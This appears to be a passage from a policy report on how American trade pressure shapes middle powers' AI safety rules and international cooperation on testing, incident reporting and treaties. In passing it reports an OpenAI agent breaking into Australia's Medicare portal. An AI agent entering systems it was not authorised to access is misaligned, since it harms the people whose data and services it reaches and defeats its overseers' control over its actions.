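| Subject | What signatories commit to | What they only recognise or agree to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A common framework for evaluating models; publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format | The role that existing networks can play in making results comparable |
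| Developers' duties | Disclosing known risks; being able to shut down models, including during training and internal use | The importance of monitoring new capabilities and protecting internal researchers |
| Outside evaluators | Supporting their work "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | |
| Incidents | Sharing information and warnings, in general terms | The value of common categories for incidents; whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
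| Liability | | The need for clear rules on large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | Secure, confidential channels provided by governments | |

Even the Paris Call's commitments are not legally binding, and they have no deadlines or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. The signatories also didn't promise to support a country that faces retaliation for an AI rule, so the declaration leaves the central problem in the model unsolved.

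It could still be useful in a dispute with Washington. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. As with the EU's code of practice, companies that signed would find it awkward to ask for tariffs against a country that enforced such standards. The promise about shutdowns also applies to models that a developer is still training or using internally, which most national rules don't clearly cover. Australia could cite it after an incident like the Medicare breach.

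Further statements are likely. The British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). In early December, Google did join Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in signing ten voluntary principles that came out of a meeting with King Charles, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It seems a company that stays out of one declaration may sign another with a different host and softer terms.

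Shared testing would probably help middle powers more than another declaration would. If ten countries paid for one team of experts and accepted its results, each would spend less, and developers would face one set of tests instead of ten. The team could keep working even if one country dropped its AI law under pressure, although that country could no longer force a developer to cooperate.

### Building AI capacity together

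Carney also said Canada was cooperating on AI with like-minded democracies so it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning great powers and giant cloud companies. The EU has gone further. In 2025 it announced a plan to raise €20 billion for very large AI data centres. Interest in such projects grew after the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026.

Building AI capacity together has an advantage over resisting tariffs together, because the partners can exclude a country that leaves. A country that stops paying for a shared model can lose access to it, whereas one that drops its AI testing rule still benefits from its neighbours' rules.

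The cost is the main obstacle. Suppose that keeping a shared model up to date costs $10 billion a year. If Washington cut a country off from all American models, the shared one would save it $10 billion in a year, but the chance of this happening is 5 percent a year. As insurance, the model is then worth $500 million a year to each country, and more than 20 countries would have to share the bill. If the model also earned money in normal times, fewer would be enough. (The costs and the probability are invented.)

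A shared model would not make its owners independent of the United States either, because their data centres would still rely mostly on American chips. Joint capacity is a useful precaution against losing access, but it would take years to weaken US pressure on AI rules.

### Do unequal stakes make a common front impossible?

Middle powers depend on the United States to very different degrees. On the earlier estimates, Canada's expected loss from retaliation is nearly six times the EU's relative to GDP, so Canada would want to settle long before the EU did. Trump pointed to this dependence after Carney's speech, saying that "Canada lives because of the United States". *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (Internationale Politik, 2026) called the speech the best account so far by a Western leader of how middle powers can cope, but asked for more realism and honesty.

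Compensation is the most practical reply. Schild (2025), in *US Coercion and EU Responses*, suggests funds for European industries hit by American measures, to gain time and make coercion less rewarding. The Commission announced a solidarity mechanism for member states that face coercion or trade retaliation, and planned to present it in December 2026. The model requires an agreement on sharing losses before Washington chooses its targets, and this mechanism comes close. But it would cover only EU members, not Canada, Brazil or Australia.

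It is harder to insure against losing US military support. Schild, a political scientist at the University of Trier, argues that the United States has "escalation dominance", meaning it can come out ahead at every level of a conflict. It can link trade to the defence of Europe and to military help for Ukraine. He says it did so in the July 2025 trade talks, and quotes Sabine Weyand, the Commission's top trade official, as saying that they "were not negotiations". On this view, the EU would be wrong to use the ACI against Washington, because retaliation makes sense only for the side that can hurt the other more. European rearmament would reduce this weakness, but not soon.

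Some events since Schild wrote in December 2025 count against the strongest version of his argument. In January Trump dropped the Greenland tariffs, even though Europe still depended just as much on American protection. In February the Supreme Court took away his fastest way to impose tariffs. By the end of October, the July fine against Google had still not led to a formal case. The United States apparently doesn't consider every dispute worth pursuing, though it may well be able to win each one.

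Giving way is risky too. Schild himself warns that it would reward coercion and invite more of it. Benzinga's *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat* (2026) quotes Aslak Berg of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, as saying that the EU "cannot accept" the precedent of making market access depend on American preferences.

The EU could also begin with an examination and a finding of coercion, which, as GTPO points out, impose no costs on the other country. Washington might still treat a finding as a provocation and respond with a new tariff. An examination is safer because the Commission can start one without a vote or a public notice. It would also shorten the delay if the EU later needed to retaliate.

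Middle powers also disagree about AI itself, as their very different laws show. A common statute is therefore unlikely, and a common minimum would tend to be no stricter than the least willing government would accept. But countries can use the same form for incident reports or accept each other's test results without having the same law. The Paris Call avoids the disagreement by referring to whatever standards each national authority sets, which helps explain how Japan, Canada and France could all sign it.

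A small group with similar rules could go further. Most of its market would have to come from the EU, because the other likely members are too small to make a developer change a model. The EU can already enforce its own rules without them. Its main reasons to protect Canada or Australia would be to keep European companies from having to compete with companies in countries with laxer rules, and to get more incident reports than it can collect alone. Those benefits may justify sharing experts and information, but probably not yet a tariff war on another country's behalf.

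## What does the pressure do to international cooperation on AI safety?

Governments can cooperate on frontier AI by testing models together, warning each other about incidents and agreeing on common rules. All of this is easier with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. American trade pressure has hindered cooperation at least once, when Washington suspended a technology deal with Britain. But it has probably done less damage than the dispute over Greenland or the Trump administration's general opposition to international AI rules.

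### How could a tariff dispute affect safety work?

The most obvious way is through lost trust. Suppose that a European testing institute finds a way around an American model's safeguards. Telling Washington would get the flaw fixed sooner, which is worth 10 to the institute's country. But American officials might use the report in a trade dispute, as evidence that Europeans pry into trade secrets, and that would cost the country 50. It should share the report only if it thinks the chance of this is below 10/50, or 20 percent. If the flaw were so dangerous that a quick fix was worth 100, sharing would pay however little the country trusted Washington. (The numbers are invented.)

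Distrust will therefore probably stop routine exchanges before it stops emergency warnings. Losing routine exchanges would still do harm, because institutes need them to notice when several small incidents have the same cause.

Washington could also make safety cooperation depend on trade concessions. Governments that fear retaliation could limit themselves to declarations, which give USTR nothing to act against. Others, tired of American pressure, could turn to organisations led by China.

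The pressure might hardly matter, however, if testers keep working together regardless of what trade officials do. It could even help if trade talks get governments to discuss AI when they otherwise wouldn't, or if Washington uses its leverage to demand safety measures.

### Two workshops on transatlantic trust

The best evidence on trust comes from two workshops that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held in May and June 2026. Mark Scott, who ran them, reports the results in DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026). Each workshop brought together 14 to 18 officials, former officials, academics, company representatives and members of civil society groups from Europe, Canada and the United States. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, so Scott could report what they said but not who said it. He chose all the participants, and Microsoft, which supported the paper, had representatives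 there.

The first workshop dealt with how police get electronic evidence from technology companies in other countries, and the second with digital sovereignty, which here mostly means depending less on American technology. Neither was about AI safety, but both are relevant to it because their subjects require Europeans and Americans to rely on each other's promises.

Participants saw 2026 as a turning point, mainly because of Washington's demands for Greenland, which they considered more important than a decade of friction over digital rules. They also mentioned American technology companies' closeness to the administration, complaints that Americans were supporting far-right parties in Europe, and a Supreme Court ruling that made it easier for the president to dismiss members of independent agencies. Tariffs are not on this list, although Scott argues that the threat of trade sanctions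 has weakened Washington's negotiating position.

The distrust has already stalled one agreement that both sides need. The EU and the US had been negotiating a deal to let European police request data directly from American companies. Participants said the talks were well advanced before Trump returned to office but had since been frozen for political reasons, and they thought negotiators could solve the remaining technical problems. The people doing this work got on well and were annoyed by the political paralysis.

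The same could happen in AI safety. Two institutes can compare their methods without a minister's approval, but a formal agreement to exchange confidential test results needs a political decision. American participants also worried that disputes over platforms would spill over into legal cooperation that was otherwise manageable. The workshops included at most 36 people, all chosen by one author, so they can't establish how common this distrust is, but they show in some detail how it can block an agreement.

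In a later article, Scott concluded that distrust is growing even as American and European policies converge. His examples include Meta's settlement in California over teenagers' use of social media, which resembles the European Commission's findings against Meta and TikTok, and similar victories for competition authorities over Google's app store. Both examples concern platform regulation. The closest parallel in frontier AI is that the White House Accord and the EU's code of practice both provide for outside evaluation.

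If Scott is right, developers could end up with similar duties on both sides of the Atlantic without any negotiation. That would make common rules less urgent, but it wouldn't do much for incident warnings, because similar laws don't ensure that officials in Washington alert their counterparts in Brussels.

### From Paris to New Delhi

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, though China and dozens of other countries supported it. Trade pressure can't explain the American refusal, because nobody was threatening the United States and the White House memorandum on foreign digital rules came out ten days later. Britain's refusal is harder to interpret because, whatever its stated objections, it was hoping to avoid American tariffs at the time.

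A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the United States did sign the final declaration, along with China, Britain and more than 80 other countries and organisations. Its position on rules had not changed, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. It could sign because the declaration was voluntary and dealt more with access to AI and its economic benefits than with severe risks.

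Governments may avoid binding commitments on AI partly because they fear retaliation, but they also avoided them before 2025. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which came out of the first summit in this series, created no legal duties, and neither did the promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. The Biden administration supported both. Canada, one of the countries most exposed to American tariffs, was among the first to join the Paris Call, which suggests that tariffs aren't the main reason for caution. This evidence is weak, though, because the Paris Call isn't binding either.

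### The testing institutes

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of a ten-member network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Members included Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

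CAISI therefore works with foreign testers while opposing some of the rules that their governments might base on the tests. It also belongs to the department that offered Europe lower steel tariffs in return for softer digital rules. A British expert who shows CAISI a draft testing standard might be giving American trade officials early notice of a future law. There's no public evidence that CAISI has passed on information this way, but foreign institutes have reason to consider the possibility.

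The international network of AI safety institutes has survived. At the end of 2025 it changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, which probably made it easier for the United States to stay. By then its members had tested models together in several languages and had begun joint tests of AI agents.

The clearest link between trade and safety work is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed in September 2025. It included a partnership between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. In December, the press reported that Washington had suspended the deal out of frustration with Britain's digital services tax, digital regulation and food standards. The partnership was a small part of a deal mostly about investment and research, so American negotiators may not have considered it.

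The suspension didn't end the practical work. Six months later, Britain's institute and US officials both tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release. But Anthropic, not the US government, gave the British testers access, and Lutnick's export order a few days later made any further access depend on a licence. Technical cooperation can apparently continue during a trade dispute as long as the developer is willing and the Commerce Department doesn't forbid it.

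### Pax Silica and the letter to 35 countries

Washington is also asking governments to choose a side in its competition with China. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. Members get access to joint investment projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. A wider group of 35 signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June 2026, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026).

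In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning those 35 countries that they would be excluded from the American coalition if they also joined China's (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race*, 2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote in the draft. They did not name China, but ruled out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

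The Chinese alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to set up in Shanghai in July. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, and Stanciuc reports that this prompted the letter. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, so Washington would lose something by expelling it. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) described growing pressure on the country to choose between the two.

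Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change it first, and there seems to be no later report that they sent it. In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the country as a partner of both sides, so either Washington had not made the threat officially or Kazakhstan had not given in to it.

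Like the tariff threats, the letter would withdraw economic benefits from a country for a policy the US government dislikes. It is milder in that a group can reasonably decide who belongs to it. Exclusion would do little direct harm to AI safety, because Pax Silica is about supply chains and investment, and countries can test models and report incidents without being members.

The indirect loss could be larger. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, the trade scholar Li Yong warns that the American approach could produce two sets of AI standards. Li has an obvious political interest in saying so, and China has created its own bloc, but the practical point is sound. If two groups of countries define dangerous capabilities differently, each group's test results are less useful to the other, and the groups may never share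 incident reports.

The phrase about duplicative initiatives is also vague enough to cover more than WAICO. A government could wonder whether an agreement among middle powers on model testing would count as duplicative. So far this hasn't been a problem. Japan, a member of Pax Silica, joined the Paris Call three months after the letter leaked, and Washington didn't publicly object.

### Are American tariffs pushing countries towards China?

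Most of the countries that agreed to work with China on AI are in the Global South, Asia Times reported in July. They have reasons to join that have little to do with tariffs. China releases cheap models that anyone can download, and Qi and Yin report that it has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. The offer is modest, since each of the other 28 signatories would get only about 36 places a year even if no other country shared them, but it is still more than many poor countries can expect from a tariff negotiation in Washington.

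WAICO would be a poor substitute for American cooperation on severe risks, because it has no power over American developers. Chinese officials also define safety differently. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing has so far treated model safety mainly as a way to protect the regime. One Chinese safety benchmark, from a think tank under the industry ministry, has a category for "sensitive politics" that includes territorial claims and historical questions. A country that adopted such tests would learn whether a chatbot follows Beijing's position on Taiwan, but not whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

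### Trade negotiators and the talks with China

While the State Department was drafting its letter, the White House was preparing its own AI talks with Beijing, which were held by trade negotiators. On 20 September 2026, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for trade talks and also discussed AI with them, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

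President Xi Jinping's state visit followed a few days later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also includes two pandas for the Atlanta zoo and tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing both AI measures in almost the same words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that there were no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

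This is the best evidence that trade conflict can help safety talks. The two governments had to meet about tariffs anyway, and the same officials could put AI on the agenda. Nothing in either list of results suggests that one side cut tariffs in exchange for the AI channel.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by the end of the month neither side had explained how the new agreement would work.

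On civilian AI, Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including those in other countries' data centres. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. So far, the two governments have kept talking about AI while restricting each other's technology.

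That separation may not last. The future of their tariff truce depends on another meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, either side could cancel the AI dialogue in protest, much as China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The UN secretary-general's deadline

On 23 November, four days after Trump's speech in Shenzhen against AI regulation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

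American opposition hasn't stopped the UN from taking smaller steps. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. Many countries that voted in favor were facing American tariffs or negotiating about them. But a government risks little by supporting a panel that only writes reports, so the vote doesn't show that these countries would accept binding obligations.

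A year is also a short time to negotiate a treaty. The Council of Europe took about two years to negotiate the AI convention it adopted in 2024, and the convention doesn't cover national security. Guterres is more likely to get a set of principles by his deadline than a treaty with inspectors.

Some American experts want Washington to take part in international talks on AI out of self-interest. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China gains influence in international bodies whenever the United States stays away, and that American companies will then face higher costs abroad. They concede that China's engagement may be mostly for show. Their argument could appeal to this administration more than one about shared risks, because it presents UN rules as a commercial contest that China is winning. But an administration persuaded by it might join the negotiations mainly to weaken the text.

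### Which kinds of cooperation need American consent?

Governments can do more without Washington than the summit disputes suggest:

| Form of cooperation | Is US consent needed? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports among middle powers | No | They have only the reports that developers or victims give them |
| Testing models already on sale | No | Testers see only what customers see, unless the developer helps |
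| Testing before release | Not normally | An export order could require a licence |
| Similar rules for selling models | No | Each country risks retaliation |
| Warnings based on American intelligence | Yes | Washington decides whom to trust |
| Limits on training | Yes, for American developers | China would have to agree too, or American developers would fear falling behind |
| A UN treaty | Not to create one, unless its text requires it | It would not bind the United States |

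A treaty's wording can make a large difference to whether it can take effect without the United States and China. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 is still not in force because its text requires 44 named countries, including those two, to ratify it. The ban on anti-personnel mines took effect in 1999 without either of them. An AI treaty that did the same could set up a shared testing body and an incident database, but it would not cover most of the developers that matter.

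### Could the United States and China leave everyone else out?

Most of the developers that have probably crossed the EU's computing threshold are American, and most of the rest are probably Chinese. The United States and China could therefore agree on rules for nearly all frontier developers without consulting any middle power.

This wouldn't necessarily be bad for other countries. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, which made Europeans safer even though they weren't part of the negotiations. A US-Chinese limit on the most dangerous training runs would also protect Australia, even if Australia didn't sign it.

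Incident reporting is different, because outsiders need the information themselves. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on links the US and China. Such a channel would not have alerted the Australian government when an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare portal. The two powers could also settle on a low standard and then treat stricter European rules as an unnecessary burden. That is speculation, but Greer would be well placed to make the argument, since he takes part in the talks with China and handles the complaints about Europe.

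Middle powers have some ways to gain a place in negotiations on AI safety. An agreement to limit training would need a way to count advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. American developers already trust British testers with unreleased models. The EU can demand incident reports from any company that sells a model there, and could pass on warnings to other governments. None of these advantages depends on lower tariffs, and governments could start using the British testing and EU incident reports before Washington and Beijing agree on anything more ambitious.

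## Would a US government that favours regulation undo these precedents?

A president who takes office in January 2029 could revoke Trump's memorandum on foreign digital rules on the first day. Lifting the tariffs would take longer, and no American president can bring back a tax or a bill that another country has dropped. The new president also might not want to undo everything, because a government can favour strict AI laws at home and still object to foreign ones. Joe Biden's record is the best guide, since he inherited an earlier version of the same dispute in 2021.

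### Who could reverse each measure?

| Measure | Who can end it | How soon after 20 January 2029 | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 memorandum | The president | The same day | The trade laws it relies on |
| Visa bans | The secretary of state | Days | The power to impose new ones |
| Section 301 tariffs | USTR | Weeks or months | The findings against the foreign rule |
| Reciprocal trade agreements in force | Either country | 19 July, after 180 days' notice | The example they set |
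| Dropped taxes and bills | Foreign parliaments | Months or years | The domestic reasons for dropping them |

Presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders at once, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office. In August 2025 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they could break US consumer protection law if they engaged in "censorship" to comply with foreign rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations*. A new president could choose a new FTC chair, who could withdraw the warning.

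A statute would be harder to undo, because only Congress could repeal it. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Portuese urged Congress to amend US trade law so that Washington could act more easily against countries with DMA-style rules, and cited a Republican bill, H.R. 4278, as a source of suitable provisions. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law while Democrats control both chambers.

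Visa bans are easy to lift and to reimpose. Trump's first administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2020. Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021, and Trump ordered new ones against the court within weeks of returning to office. Researchers have sued over the present bans, so American courts could end them before a change of government does. But no later government could undo the exposure of people's names. *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026) reports that the House Judiciary Committee published unredacted correspondence identifying nearly 30 EU officials and civil society representatives.

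### Why tariffs can outlive the president who imposed them

A new president can direct USTR to end a Section 301 tariff, but the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* requires USTR to first consult the American industry concerned and hear from anyone else the change would affect. It sets no minimum time for this, so a determined government could probably finish within weeks.

The four-year expiry rule is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The forced-labour duties of July 2026 would lapse in July 2030, 18 months into the next presidency, unless an American industry that benefits from them asks to keep them. If one does, USTR must review how well the duties work and what they cost the economy, including consumers. The statute sets no deadline for the review and doesn't suspend the duties in the meantime.

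Trade measures usually outlast the administration that imposed them, as Trump's tariffs on China did. From 7 May to 5 July 2022, companies could ask to keep the first set, which dated from July 2018, according to Great Lakes Customs Law's *USTR Conducts 4-Year Review of China Tariffs (Section 301)*. Enough companies asked to prevent those tariffs from lapsing. Biden's USTR took until May 2024 to finish its review, then kept the tariffs and raised some of them, including the one on electric cars, which rose to 100 percent. The tariffs have now reached their second four-year review, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *USTR Kicks Off Second Four-Year Review of Section 301 Tariffs on China*.

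Tariffs on allies may be easier to end than tariffs on China, which have supporters in both parties. But any tariff gives the industry it protects a reason to defend it. If the US put a tariff on French wine in a dispute over an AI fine, Californian winemakers could ask to keep it after the dispute was over. Biden didn't have this problem with the digital tax cases, because USTR had suspended those duties before anyone benefited from them. A government that wants its successor to be able to settle a dispute should therefore threaten tariffs without collecting them.

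The findings behind a tariff can last even longer than the tariff. When Biden's USTR closed the last digital tax cases in November 2021, the titles of its notices included both "Termination of Action" and "Further Monitoring". USTR never withdrew its finding that the taxes were unreasonable and discriminatory. In February 2025 Trump told USTR to consider reopening the same cases.

### Trade agreements and abandoned laws

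A new government could keep the reciprocal trade agreements and stop enforcing their digital clauses. CSIS raises the possibility that a later administration will quietly abandon them. But if the text stays in force, a Malaysian official planning an AI law in 2030 would have to consider that a later president might enforce it. Cancelling the whole agreement would remove the clause, but also the tariff cap that Malaysia signed it for. The best solution is probably an exchange of letters in which both governments agree that a safety rule applying equally to all developers doesn't breach the agreement. A later president could still repudiate the letters, but that would be more visible than reversing an unwritten policy of non-enforcement.

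Abandoned laws are the hardest to restore. Canada announced its digital services tax in November 2020 and took more than three years to enact it. Once the promised repeal is complete, a future government would need a new bill to bring the tax back. India could move faster because it created its levies through annual finance laws.

Canada might find it worthwhile to bring back its digital services tax if a new US president dropped the threat of trade retaliation. But a change of president would probably not revive laws that failed mostly for domestic reasons, such as Canada's AI bill and the EU's AI liability directive.

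### What did Biden do about digital taxes?

In June 2021, Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, announced and suspended duties of 25 percent on about $2 billion of goods. This was surprisingly harsh, since Biden had promised to repair relations with allies. But the duties gave him leverage in the talks on a global tax agreement, and dropping the cases would have suggested that Washington accepted the digital services taxes.

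More than 130 countries agreed on the outline of a new international tax system that October. Under the settlement that followed, five European countries could keep their digital services taxes until the part of the system meant to replace them took effect, but promised to credit companies for some of the tax they paid in the meantime. In return, the United States ended its tariff actions.

That part of the system never took effect. The truce expired in June 2024 with the taxes still in place, and two months later Biden's administration started formal consultations under the North American trade agreement over Canada's new tax. This was milder than Trump's approach because it used a dispute procedure that Canada had accepted, but the complaint was much the same.

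### Why did Washington change its mind at the World Trade Organization?

In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew support for several American proposals in WTO talks on online trade. These proposals would have protected the free flow of data between countries, limited laws that require companies to store data locally, and restricted governments' access to source code. CSIS explains that the administration wanted to avoid limiting its own regulatory choices. Congress was debating new rules on privacy, competition and AI, and American companies could have used a WTO commitment to argue against those rules.

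The source-code proposal matters most for AI safety, because it resembles the clause that could stop Malaysia from demanding access to a model. But the withdrawal didn't free regulators from existing duties, and the source-code rule in the North American agreement stayed in force.

The decision was controversial within Biden's party. Ron Wyden, the Democratic chair of the Senate Finance Committee, said it would help China. The committee's later Republican chair, Mike Crapo, told a hearing in February 2025 that the United States had "lost ground" by turning its back on digital trade rules, which he said had led the EU and South Korea to target American companies (Axios (2025)). But France had introduced its digital tax in 2019 and the EU had passed the DMA in 2022, both before the decision.

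Biden's two seemingly inconsistent choices both protected American interests. The tariff cases defended American companies and tax revenue, while the WTO withdrawal defended the US government's freedom to regulate. Other countries' freedom to regulate was at most a side benefit. A later government that favours regulation would therefore probably keep opposing digital taxes, but it would have much less reason to attack foreign rules on AI testing and incident reports, especially if it wanted similar rules at home.

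### What can the new Congress change?

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They can block nominees and investigate the administration, but Trump still runs trade policy and can veto their bills. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even then, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

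The most immediate change is at the House Judiciary Committee. Under the Republican Jim Jordan, it led much of the congressional campaign against European digital rules. Jordan loses the chair and its subpoena power in January, and the Democrat Jamie Raskin is due to take over. Tech Policy Press' *Washington and Brussels Vie for Control Over Big Tech* reports that Raskin called one of the hearings a "drive-by hit against a strong democratic ally". Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher whom the committee investigated, told Jahangir and Jackson that Europe would find friends in Congress but that the White House "has a bigger stick". Kenneth Haar of Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, thinks Trump may even be tougher on the EU now that he is weaker at home.

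Congress has one way to restrain Trump that doesn't require a two-thirds majority. It could use a spending bill to bar USTR from spending money to pursue foreign AI safety laws. Trump would then have to accept the ban or veto the whole bill and risk a government shutdown. Democrats would be unlikely to use so much bargaining power for this, though, because they have other priorities, such as electricity prices, and Washington hasn't yet opened a case against an AI law.

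Some Democrats also want to challenge foreign digital rules. Suzan DelBene, a Democrat from Washington State who co-chaired the Digital Trade Caucus, agreed with her Republican co-chair in late 2024 that the United States should push back against digital trade restrictions (Axios' *What's next for digital trade* (2024)). She also wanted to protect the digital rules in the North American agreement and highlight the harm from across-the-board tariffs. Republicans are more united and more willing to use tariffs. At his confirmation hearing, Jamieson Greer said that the United States should not be "outsourcing our regulation to the European Union or Brazil or anyone else".

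Greer objects to who makes the rules, not to how strict they are. A Democrat could agree with him and still want American law to impose heavy obligations on American developers.

### AI bills in Congress

Several US bills would impose stricter duties on frontier developers than current law does. The Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards, and a developer could be fined up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. One violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, less than a sixth of the largest fine that a developer with $20 billion of turnover could face under the EU's general-purpose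 rules.

An older bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, goes further on release. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced model in "interstate or foreign commerce" until the model met safety criteria in a programme run by the Energy Department (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026. A Senate draft from the same month would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

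The AI Kill Switch Act, from one Democrat and one Republican in the House, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or stop a dangerous model in an emergency (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the most radical bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

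Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will expire. Democrats plan to start again with bills on independent testing and liability, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The article reports that such bills are unlikely to pass under Trump, but quotes Ed Mills of the investment firm Raymond James saying a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Lori Trahan, a leading Democrat on AI, argues that the party can't wait until 2028 (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Hashim expects a law with mandatory testing within months and thinks Trump might sign it. That seems optimistic after Trump's speech at the APEC summit, although he has already accepted voluntary audits.

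### Could the trade clauses hurt America's own AI rules?

One prediction is that a later government will inherit weaker foreign partners and trade clauses that others can use against its own laws. Project DisCo, a technology industry blog, has pointed out a similar conflict in competition law, where Congress might consider the kind of legislation the administration is fighting abroad.

The legal risk from the new agreements is small, because their digital clauses mostly bind only the other country. Malaysia, for example, can't use its promise about source code to challenge an American law. But the North American agreement's source-code rule binds all three members. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department ask for a model's code, training data and weights. If the department demanded code from a Canadian developer as a condition for selling in the United States, Canada could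 argue that this broke the agreement. The US government would answer that the exception for regulators covers safety examinations, and it would have a good chance of winning.

The political problem is larger. The Consumer Choice Center's *The US Must Restrain Brussels to Win the AI Race* recommends that Washington build on the Malaysian and Cambodian deals and pass a single federal standard for AI. These aims are compatible if the standard is light. But if Congress made developers submit their models for approval, the United States would be asking Malaysia to promise not to impose a requirement on American companies that Washington already imposes on them. It would also be discouraging other countries from copying American safety law.

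The prediction about weaker partners is harder to judge. A US government that wanted to coordinate AI rules in 2029 would find no general AI law in Canada and only small fines in South Korea, but American pressure explains little of either. The EU's AI Office, the British testing institute and perhaps an Australian regulator could also help it investigate incidents. So far Washington has probably lost more by refusing to join others than by weakening them. In autumn 2026 France proposed that the G7, a group of large rich democracies, coordinate safety evaluations and share information about incidents. *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that the Trump administration blocked the plan. A new president could accept a similar offer within weeks.

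### Could a later president use the leverage to spread safety standards?

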